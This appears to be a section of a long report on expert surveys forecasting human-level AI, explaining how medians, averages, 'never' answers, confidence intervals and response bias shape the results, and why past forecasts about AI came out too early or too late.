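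Careless answers are sometimes obvious, like the falling probabilities in the 2023 survey. Of the people who made that mistake, 67 also gave sets of three probabilities that added up to 100, as if they were dividing 100 percent among three dates. Others typed a calendar year instead of a number of years. In the 2011 poll by Sandberg and Bostrom, one respondent confused a training match with IBM's Watson's actual *Jeopardy!* match and thought Watson had already won. But pollsters can remove or correct only the mistakes they notice. If someone types 50 years instead of 5, the answer looks like a sincere opinion.

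Rounding explains very little of the spread. Most people in the 2011 poll rounded their dates to the nearest decade, which moves an answer by five years at most. The middle half of their answers for when machines would have a 50 percent chance of matching human intelligence spanned 40 years. Rounding can have a larger effect on the median, because if many people answer 2040 or 2050, a few changes of mind may move it by a decade.

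| Source of spread | What it looks like in the data | What happens if more people answer |
|---|---|---|
| A person's own uncertainty | A wide gap between that person's 10 and 90 percent years | Nothing changes |
| Disagreement between people | 50 percent years that lie far apart | The pollster can measure it better, but it does not shrink |
| Different readings of the question | Random groups answer differently when the wording changes | Nothing changes unless the question improves |
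| Carelessness and rounding | Impossible probabilities and clusters at round years | Random slips tend to cancel out in the combined figure, but individual answers stay as noisy as before |

### Five people and a median of 2050

Suppose that in 2026 five people give these answers about some form of human-level AI.

| Person | 50 percent year | Probability by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2032 | 70% |
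| B | 2038 | 55% |
| C | 2050 | 30% |
| D | 2080 | 10% |
| E | 2150 | 2% |

The median date is 2050, and the interquartile range runs from B's 2038 to D's 2080. The mean is 2070, mostly because E's date is so late. If E had said 2250, the mean would be 2090 and the median would still be 2050.

A newspaper would probably report that experts expect human-level AI in 2050, and a reader might conclude that nobody need worry about 2040. But the average probability for 2040 is

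(70 + 55 + 30 + 10 + 2) / 5 ≈ 33 percent

A median of 2050 is compatible with a one in three chance by 2040 for two reasons. First, a person's 50 percent year is the middle of their forecast, so half the probability falls before it. C, whose date is the median, gives a 30 percent chance by 2040. Second, the median doesn't reflect how early the early answers are. A and B both think the machine will probably exist by 2040, and they contribute 25 of the 33 percentage points.

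The same numbers show how much of the group's uncertainty about 2040 comes from disagreement among its members. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the variance (a standard measure of uncertainty) is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the event happens.

- For the group's average of 33.4 percent, the variance is 0.334 × 0.666 ≈ 0.222.
- The average of the five people's own variances is about 0.155.
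- The difference, 0.067, is the variance of the five probabilities around their average.

About 70 percent of the total uncertainty comes from each person's own uncertainty, and about 30 percent from disagreement between people. In the expert panel's first waves, the split was about even.

If the five all settled on 33 percent after discussion, they would no longer disagree, but the group's uncertainty about 2040 would still be 0.222. Agreement makes a forecast more precise only if people agree on a probability closer to 0 or 100 percent.

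### Medians, averages and odds

To combine complete forecasts, you need each person's probability for every year. The next table adds three more years, with invented probabilities that fit the five people's dates.

| By | A | B | C | D | E | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 40% | 20% | 8% | 1% | 0% | 14% | 8% |
| 2040 | 70% | 55% | 30% | 10% | 2% | 33% | 30% |
| 2050 | 82% | 72% | 50% | 18% | 4% | 45% | 50% |
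| 2100 | 97% | 94% | 80% | 62% | 28% | 72% | 80% |

The average starts above the median because A and B raise it, and ends below the median because D and E lower it. Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, for full automation of labor and for all four jobs in the 2023 survey. In each case the median also put more of the probability into fewer years, which made the group look more confident. In the example, the median is C's forecast, so it would not move even if A became certain that the machine will arrive next year.

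Averaging makes sense if you think one of the five is right but you can't tell which. Each then has a one in five chance of being right, so your own probability for 2040 should be the average, 33 percent. The median makes more sense if you suspect the extreme answers are careless. Adamczewski chose the median partly for convenience, since you get the same curve whether you take the median of the probabilities or of the years, and had very low confidence that it was the better method.

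Some forecasters prefer to average the odds. A probability of 70 percent is odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33, and 2 percent is odds of about 0.02. Multiplying the five people's odds together, taking the fifth root and converting back gives 24 percent for 2040. This method gives extreme answers more weight than an ordinary average does. If E lowered 2 percent to 0.1 percent, the combined figure would fall from 24 to 14 percent, while the ordinary average would stay at 33. That helps if E has good reason to be so sure, but E may only be overconfident. If E said zero, the combined figure would be zero, whatever the others answered. Adamczewski couldn't use the method on the 2023 answers without altering them, because for nearly every year many people's curves were indistinguishable from 0 or 100 percent.

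A single curve does not show where the answers cluster. Adamczewski found one large group of probabilities near zero and another near 100 percent for full automation of labor by 2080 or 2100, so it is better to publish the range of answers along with the curve. When Adamczewski merged the questions about tasks and occupations, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities of 1 to 60 percent for full automation by 2048 and 25 to 100 percent by 2103.

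### What to do with "never"

A respondent who answers "never" gives an opinion but no year. For example, E might answer "never" instead of 2150 and give every year a probability of zero.

| Treatment of E | Median year | Average probability by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave E out | 2044 | 41% |
| Count E as later than everyone else, with zero probability | 2050 | 33% |

Leaving out "never" answers makes the group look more optimistic. Müller and Bostrom left them out, including 28 for the 90 percent year. If the other 142 respondents all gave dates, counting the 28 as later than any date would move the median from the middle of those dates, ordered from earliest to latest, to about 60 percent of the way through them. The same correction would hardly change the median for the 50 percent year, because only 7 people answered "never".

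The 2023 AI Impacts survey kept these answers and counted them as zero in its average of probabilities, which limits how high the average can go. If E never gives the machine any chance, the average of the five can't exceed 80 percent, even in the year 3000. In Adamczewski's reanalysis, the combined forecast for full automation of labor under the original method reached 50 percent in 2110 but 80 percent only in 2843, partly because respondents who thought it would take many centuries, or would never happen, kept the average down.

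People who answer "never" may still think the machine is possible. Someone who sees a 70 percent chance that it will ever exist can name a year by which it is 50 percent likely to exist, but no year by which it is 90 percent likely. Three of the 35 people in the 2011 poll gave answers of this kind. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, at least 21 of the 28 people who ticked "never" did so only for the 90 percent year, so they may have thought that the machine would probably come.

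The two-part AGI question from the Forecasting Research Institute avoids the problem, because it records such doubts separately from the date.

### What a confidence interval measures

Newspapers often report polls with a margin of error, and the AI Impacts surveys draw a similar band, a 95 percent confidence interval, around their combined forecasts. The band shows how much the combined figure might have changed if the survey had happened to reach other people from the same population. For an average, it is roughly

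average ± 1.96 × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the answers and n is the number of people. The five probabilities for 2040 have a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. If larger groups held the same mixture of views, their intervals would be as follows.

| People | Average | 95 percent confidence interval | Range of individual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33% | 26% to 41% | 2% to 70% |
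| 500 | 33% | 31% to 36% | 2% to 70% |
| 5,000 | 33% | 33% to 34% | 2% to 70% |

With enough respondents, the interval around the combined forecast shrinks to almost nothing, even if people disagree just as much as they would in a small survey. Grace and colleagues warn readers about this because the interval around their HLMI forecast was narrower in 2023 than in 2022. Nearly four times as many people answered in 2023, which by itself would make the interval about half as wide. Adamczewski notes that an interval wide enough to hold 95 percent of the individual forecasts would cover almost the whole graph.

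A narrow interval isn't evidence that a forecast is right. The surveys' intervals come from *bootstrapping*, in which a computer repeatedly draws new samples from the answers already collected and recalculates the result each time. This doesn't account for people who didn't reply, or show how the answers would change if the question were different. The combined dates for HLMI and full automation of labor were 69 years apart, even though both came from hundreds of answers. Nor does a larger survey correct an error that every respondent shares. If they all wrongly assume that computers will keep getting cheaper, more answers will narrow the interval but leave the resulting error in place.

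### Who gets asked and who answers

Whom a survey invites can change its result by decades. AI Impacts lists a 2017 poll by the AI researcher Toby Walsh that asked when machines would have a 50 percent chance of matching human intelligence. The median answer was 2061 among 200 AI experts, 2065 among 101 robotics experts and 2039 among 548 non-experts. Pooling all the answers would have produced a date that mainly reflected the non-experts.

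Then people decide whether to reply. In 2023 the response rate was 15 percent, so the average view of everyone invited was

0.15 × (respondents' average) + 0.85 × (non-respondents' average)

Suppose the 15 percent who responded gave HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2047. If the non-respondents would have given 40 percent, the average for everyone invited would be 41.5 percent. Without any assumptions about the non-respondents, that average could be anywhere from 7.5 to 92.5 percent. The possible range is even wider for the poll of neuroscientists that drew six replies.

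Those extremes are implausible, because people who ignore a survey are usually much like people who answer it. A response rate of 15 percent is also ordinary. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26 percent, and an expected rate of about 10 percent for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Their invitation was vague about the subject, but it linked to their earlier surveys, so recipients could easily find out the topic.

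A high response rate does not make up for a narrow invitation list, as the general AI conferences in Müller and Bostrom's poll show.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports a more direct check. Among its respondents, 28 percent had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk, compared with 14 percent of the people originally invited. How far this distorts an average depends on how different the groups are:

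distortion = (28% − 14%) × (difference between the two groups' average answers)

If people with such ties gave an event a 60 percent chance and everyone else gave it 30 percent, the average would be about 4 percentage points too high. The researchers corrected for this by giving these respondents less weight, and the results hardly changed. They also corrected for having too few employees of the top AI companies, who made up 18 percent of those invited but only 8 percent of respondents. If both groups tend to expect rapid progress, the two imbalances may have partly canceled out.

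Weighting works only for characteristics the researchers know, and only if respondents resemble nonrespondents with the same characteristics. Researchers can't weight for the most important characteristic, how soon a person expects human-level AI, because they don't know it for anyone who didn't reply.

People who expect human-level AI soon are also more likely to choose work related to it, as the AI safety leaders did, so a group may lean towards early dates years before anyone surveys it. AI Impacts points out that researchers in general AI have another reason to name early dates, because people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. But these researchers work on the problem most directly, so they may know something that others don't.

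The same puzzle appears in answers about risk. In the 2023 survey, researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median 9 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, compared with 5 percent among those who had thought little about it. Thinking about the subject may have made people worry, or worried people may have spent more time thinking about it, and a single survey can't show which. Finding out whether early dates come from expertise or from self-selection would require surveying the same students before they choose a specialty and again years later.

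### Do the experts know nothing?

When experts disagree by a century, there is some reason to doubt that they know anything about the subject. Whatever year the machine arrives, at least two of the five invented experts will be wrong by more than ten years. Clearer definitions would not fix the problem, because people with similar training who work in the same organization and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions, as Sarma and colleagues point out. Grace and colleagues add that if small changes in wording change the answers a lot, even the combined answer to any one question may be a poor guide.

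Wide disagreement shows that many individuals must be wrong, but not that their combined probability is wrong. Agreement wouldn't show that it was right, either. If five people all said 2045, they would look much more knowledgeable, but they could all be mistaken. Only a record of past forecasts can show how much experts know.

Even if you trust the experts very little, the spread is a good reason not to be confident in any single date. In the example, the average probability rises by about 20 percentage points during the 2030s and by 12 during the 2040s. Someone who insists on the 2030s may be right, but the group gives that decade only about a 20 percent chance, so that person needs an argument that the others have missed. So does someone who is sure that machines won't match human intelligence before 2050, because the group gives that a 45 percent chance.

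You can prepare without an agreed date. Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasts to the scenarios used by military planners, who decide how to respond to a crisis without first agreeing on how likely it is. They suggest choosing in advance what evidence would change the plan. One of their examples is an AI system that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, which would be a reason to rethink any plan that assumes human-level AI will arrive late. If METR's time horizons keep growing at their recent pace, models will be able to complete tasks that involve two weeks of work (about 80 hours) by around mid-2027, but only with a 50 percent success rate.

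## Why estimates have come out too early or too late

Some forecasts about AI are now old enough to check. The best-known ones from the 1950s and 1960s were decades too early. In 2016, researchers thought machines wouldn't be able to do some kinds of mathematics until the 2050s, but AI was doing them by 2026. The habits of thought behind both errors are still common.

### Herbert Simon and the early optimists

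Herbert Simon, who helped found AI research, said in a 1957 talk that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He expected them to handle the full range of human problems in the "visible future", which is too vague to check. But he also predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would write music that critics took seriously. A computer first beat a reigning chess champion in a match in 1997, forty years after the talk.

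Simon also predicted that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". People often date this remark to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016) traces it to 1960, so the deadline was 1980. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level machines, because Simon wrote in the same passage that people would keep a *comparative advantage* in some jobs. For example, if machines were scarce, and did bookkeeping ten times as fast as a person but drove a bulldozer only slightly better, it would make sense to use them for bookkeeping and leave the bulldozers to people.

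This defense is only partly convincing. Comparative advantage determines who will do a job, but Simon had written that machines would be technically capable of doing every job. That was wrong, whatever he expected employers to do. His list of the jobs people would keep longest looks much more accurate. It included manual work in rough surroundings, operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face.

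Other pioneers were just as hopeful. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that a machine able to set off an explosion of scientific progress would arrive in 1978. By 1970 he expected it around 1994, give or take ten years, so his expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

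The most extreme prediction from the period may not be genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot named Shakey could explore the moon alone for months. According to one history, Shakey could barely get down a straight corridor.

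Muehlhauser checked the original sources to see how widespread this optimism was. He concluded that it was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that many people didn't share it. Most early AI papers contain no predictions about how fast the field would progress, and optimists had more reason than skeptics to make them. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. At a 1961 panel discussion, John McCarthy and Minsky tried to win over John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, who asked whether he would live long enough to see Minsky's bets settled.

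The next AI boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about *expert systems*, programs that apply a specialist's rules to one narrow job. Muehlhauser found only three forecasts made between 1971 and 1992 in a collection of 65 individual forecasts. So the common claim that AI researchers have promised human-level machines in every decade since the 1950s fits the first two decades much better than the next two.

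### Is it always twenty years away?

People often joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested this on 257 AI predictions that two researchers had collected from the literature since 1950. Only 95 of them included a timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year. He used the year the predictor gave a 50 percent chance, if there was one, and otherwise the middle of the predicted range.

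Past predictions give some support to the joke that AI is always twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions that one study classed as expert, 21 (34 percent) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others (39 percent). One explanation is that twenty years is convenient because it is close enough to make the work seem important and far enough away that nobody will check the prediction during the predictor's career.

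But a person can keep saying "twenty years" without any such motive. Anyone who gives each coming year a 3.4 percent chance of a breakthrough will always put the 50 percent date 20 years away, and can be criticized only for not lowering the figure as years pass without one. The cluster may also reflect whose forecasts were collected. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of the forecasts in a related collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and Alexander Kruel's interviews.

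AI Impacts reported in 2016 that Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts' predictions with everyone else's relied on a misread spreadsheet column. Their often-quoted conclusion that the two groups' predictions looked just alike, which would suggest that expertise adds nothing, is therefore unreliable. Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions that had already failed had much the same waiting times as the rest, and took this as a sign that newer predictions share the old errors. This evidence is weak too, because only predictions with early enough dates could have failed by 2012.

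Armstrong and Sotala got a clearer result when they tested another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, named this the Maes-Garreau law. The researchers could estimate how long the predictor would live for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22 percent) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years before and after the expected death, about 17 percent would have fallen that close by chance, so the predictions give the theory almost no support.

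The best-supported finding is that experts' estimates differed widely, often by fifty years or more. Armstrong and Sotala had expected this because research shows that expert judgment works best on repeated tasks where people soon learn whether they were right. Nobody has had that kind of practice at predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

### Scoring the forecasts from 2016

The AI Impacts surveys give researchers some of that missing feedback because they also cover smaller achievements. In 2016, each respondent received four tasks chosen at random from a list of 32 and estimated when each would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to.

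Levermore (2023) checked the answers in February 2023, using the medians from people who had given years. He judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks and estimated that the researchers had expected about 9.

Levermore also calculated a *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the probability somebody gave an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a person who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. When he made all their dates 1.2 times as far away, the score worsened to 0.25, and when he made them 1.2 times closer, it worsened to 0.24.

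That sounds like a good result, but a much simpler forecast would have done about as well. Someone who knew nothing about the individual tasks, and gave every one of them a probability of 10 in 32, would have scored

(10/32) × (22/32) ≈ 0.21

Nobody in 2016 knew that the right number was 10, though, and Levermore penalized the researchers slightly by rounding their probabilities down. When he shuffled the dates among the tasks at random, the score rose to 0.31, so the researchers did have some idea of which tasks would come first.

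The total came out right partly because errors in opposite directions canceled out. The median respondent expected AI to do eight tasks within the period that Levermore checked, and it had done four of them. The other four were folding laundry and three kinds of video game. AI had also done six tasks that the median respondent didn't expect until 2026, most of them involving language or code.

The table compares some of the forecasts with the outcomes. The first date is the median answer from people who gave years, as published by AI Impacts. The second is the combined forecast by Grace and colleagues, which also includes people who gave probabilities. The verdicts for 2023 are Levermore's.

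| Task | Median answer | Combined forecast | Had AI done it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2020 | 2019 | Not by February 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing store employee | 2021 | 2022 | Not by February 2023 |
| Win half its games against the best StarCraft II players, seeing only the screen | 2021 | 2022 | Not by February 2023 |
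| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a person | 2026 | 2024 | By February 2023 |
| Write concise, readable Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 2024 | By February 2023 |
| Turn a short video into a realistic one from a very different angle | 2026 | 2028 | By February 2023 |
| Beat the best Go players after only as many games as they have played | 2024 | 2034 | Not by February 2023 |
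| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2050 | Very probably by 2026 |
| Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2066 | 2059 | Very probably by 2026 |

If researchers give an event a 50 percent chance of happening by a certain date, that date should pass without the event about half the time, so no single row shows that they were wrong. The pattern across the rows is more informative. The forecast date for robots folding laundry had already passed when Levermore checked, though robots may do it well by now. The mathematics forecasts were off by decades.

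The exact wording matters for several of these. The Go question, for example, was about learning from about as much practice as a human gets. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, two months before the survey opened, but that win doesn't count because AlphaGo had played perhaps a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had played about 50,000 in his life. Whether the forecast is overdue depends on which of the two dates you use.

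The theorem task requires the machine to come up with the theorems as well as prove them. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem doesn't meet that requirement, because people had already posed the problem. But "feasible" means only that a top lab could do the task within a year if it tried. A lab whose agents can settle a Millennium Prize Problem in 88 hours could very probably also get them to propose and prove publishable theorems. The Putnam competition should be easier, because its questions have known solutions.

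### The newer surveys, and a date that went backward

The researchers who answered in 2022 and 2023 knew far more about language models, but some of their forecasts were no better. According to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, the 2022 respondents expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027, about three years later than the combined forecast from 2016. Levermore judged that AI could do it by February 2023, roughly half a year after the 2022 survey closed. By the survey's definition, the task was therefore already feasible when respondents predicted it was five years away.

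Part of this delay comes from the method. The curves that AI Impacts fits to people's answers start on the day of the survey, so the combined date for a task is always in the future, even if AI did the task last year. But the curves for the 2016 survey also started on the survey date, so this can't explain why the date moved later.

In 2023 Grace and colleagues added seven tasks to their survey. One was to solve a problem from a list of long-standing unsolved mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, without further human help. Respondents expected AI to do this around 2050, about 20 years after it could write a bestselling novel. OpenAI's agents did it less than three years after the survey, unless Tristan Buckmaster's complaint about where the method came from means that they had human help.

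Respondents to that survey gave all but six of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. Four of the six exceptions were in mathematics or AI research: proving publishable theorems, solving the famous problem, replicating a machine learning paper and writing a new one. Another was installing the wiring in a house, which respondents expected to be feasible before either of the mathematical tasks.

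### What makes forecasts too early

People who can't yet see all the parts of a problem will underestimate how long it takes to solve. Some early AI researchers believed that chess contained the essence of human thought, so a machine that mastered it would be most of the way to general intelligence. The computer that eventually beat the world champion could only play chess. Researchers also underestimated translation. Shannon suspected in 1963 that a computer would need some notion of what the words meant to translate well, and that this might take a long time. Three years later an official committee found that nobody had managed to translate general scientific text by machine, and the US government canceled its funding for the work.

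Small risks of delay also add up over a plan. If each of ten independent steps has a 90 percent chance of finishing on time, the chance that all ten do is about 35 percent.

Working on a project makes this worse. Armstrong and Sotala cite research showing that managers estimate a project's length fairly well if they aren't directly involved in it. Markram and Hawkins were both estimating their own work when Markram gave ten years for a simulated brain and Hawkins gave five for a theory of the cortex.

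Knowing a kind of work well doesn't always make AI researchers optimistic about automating it. In 2016 they expected machines to replace truck drivers and surgeons well before AI researchers, although AI research was the job they knew best. Perhaps people are too optimistic about a task they are about to attempt because they picture it going well, but too pessimistic about whether a machine can do their job because they remember the awkward parts.

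The need for funding gives researchers a reason to promise too much. Patrick Winston, an AI researcher at MIT, told *Fortune* in 1982 that when funding was hard to get, researchers had become "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Broken promises then gave researchers a reason to be cautious. At a 1984 panel, senior researchers introduced the term "AI winter" to warn younger colleagues about what would happen if they oversold the field again. A researcher who remembers that kind of collapse has good reason to give a distant date or no date at all.

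Knowing what a forecaster stands to gain isn't enough to correct a forecast. The heads of AI companies have been too optimistic before, but 80,000 Hours also counts them among those who have been most right about recent progress. Academics with nothing to sell were off by years in predicting when AI would be able to write simple code.

### Hanson's question and the straight line

Robin Hanson asked experts about past progress in their specialties, and their answers implied that most specialties would need a total of more than 200 years to reach human level. Experts who were asked directly for a date at around the same time put human-level AI only 30 or 40 years away.

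*Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (Grace, 2015) lists possible reasons for the clash. Hanson asked very few people, and they may have worked in slow specialties. He asked in conversation, and the answers agreed with his own views. People asked for a date may think about their plans, as Markram did, while people asked about the past think about how long things actually took. People asked for a date may also expect advances in a few fast-moving specialties to solve the problems of all the others.

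AI Impacts later asked many more researchers a version of Hanson's question. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, slightly sooner than the 24 years researchers gave when asked directly about HLMI, so projecting from past progress doesn't always produce a late date. The calculation is crude because nobody knows how many specialties have to reach human level before machines can do everything.

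Hanson's result depends heavily on his assumption of steady progress. A field that has covered 7.5 percent of the distance in 20 years needs another 247 years at a constant speed. If its speed has been doubling every five years and continues to do so, it needs only about 18. In that case, the field covered 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of distance in its first four five-year periods. Those 15 units are 7.5 percent of the distance, so the whole distance is 200 units. The next three periods add 16, 32 and 64 units, for a total of 127, and the field covers the remaining 73 about three years into the period after that.

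The same history can therefore produce an estimate of 247 years or 18. Shannon described the mistake in 1963, in a passage Muehlhauser quotes: "we are inclined to extrapolate into the future along a straight line". Hanson's experts had some reason to do this, since they saw little sign that their fields were speeding up. By 2023, 60 percent of researchers said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in their field, while 17 percent said it had been faster in the first.

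Assuming that every trend is and will remain exponential would be just as careless. Computers improved exponentially throughout the years when Good's predicted date kept moving later.

### Slow updating, and waiting for a theory

Forecasters can also change their estimates too little when they see new evidence. In 2020, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from hundreds of people, put AGI 50 years away. By February 2026, the median date was 2033. A large change can be reasonable, since ChatGPT was a surprise. But a forecaster who can predict which way their estimate will move next year should move it now. A long run of changes in one direction suggests that forecasters were responding to news too gradually. That run may have ended, because the Metaculus date became two years later over the year before February 2026.

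Estimates have also come out too late because people believed that engineers must understand a skill before they can build it. In 1961 Shannon argued that a computer can imitate another machine only if somebody can describe that machine exactly, which nobody could do for the brain. He guessed that language and pattern recognition would need a new kind of computer, in which groups of components worked together and no single component had a simple job. He thought such a machine might be very hard to design. Neural networks fit his description fairly well, but nobody had to work out what each connection should do, because training on examples set the connections automatically.

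The belief that machines can't match human intelligence until we have a theory of how people think can also produce dates that are too early, if people expect that theory too soon. According to one history of the field, early AI researchers agreed that they would have to learn how people think, and assumed that this would take only a few years.

Armstrong and Sotala made a related distinction between *grind*, meaning progress that comes from steady work and money, and *insight*, which needs a new idea. They thought people could predict grind fairly well and insight hardly at all. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Its age, they wrote in 2012, hinted that it probably wasn't about to fall. If all you know about a problem is that it has resisted for T years, a rough rule puts the chance of a solution in the next t years at t/(T +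 t). For the 14 years from 2012 to 2026, that is

14 / (153 + 14) ≈ 8 percent

A proof arrived in November 2026, with the help of AI. OpenAI had got its answer on Navier–Stokes by running 10,000 agents at once, which looks a lot like sheer effort. If companies can get insight by using more computing power, forecasters who added decades to their estimates to allow for missing ideas added too many.

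That may not apply to every missing idea. Mathematicians had stated both problems precisely, and a computer can check a proof. Armstrong and Sotala pointed out that with human-level AI, we don't know which insights are missing.

### Late on mathematics, early on laundry

The jobs in the surveys show the same split as the tasks. Between 2016 and 2023 respondents moved their dates for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople later, and their date for AI researchers earlier. Work that involves moving through the world or dealing with customers seemed harder to automate than before, while a job done mostly at a computer seemed easier. In 1960 Simon was roughly right about the order in which machines would master these kinds of work, although he was wrong about the date. The 2016 respondents, by contrast, expected machines to fold laundry 37 years before they could prove theorems.

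One likely reason estimates have come out too early or too late is that a program can check a model's practice proofs, while a robot has to pick up a real shirt each time it practices.

A forecast for HLMI is hard to judge from its parts, because HLMI requires machines to do every task and so arrives only with the last one. Suppose somebody in 2016 expected machines to master mathematics in 2059 and all physical work in 2035, and therefore expected HLMI in 2059. If AI mastered mathematics in 2026 and robots master the last physical job in 2059, the HLMI date will be exactly right, even though the forecast for mathematics was 33 years too late and the one for physical work was 24 years too early.

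It also means that the error on theorems can't be used to correct every other forecast. Experts' forecasts for mathematics and coding put the dates too late, which is a fair reason to suspect that their dates for AGI are still too late if AGI covers only work at a computer, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. If a milestone includes plumbing and surgery, the last tasks that machines master may be the ones on which researchers have been too optimistic.
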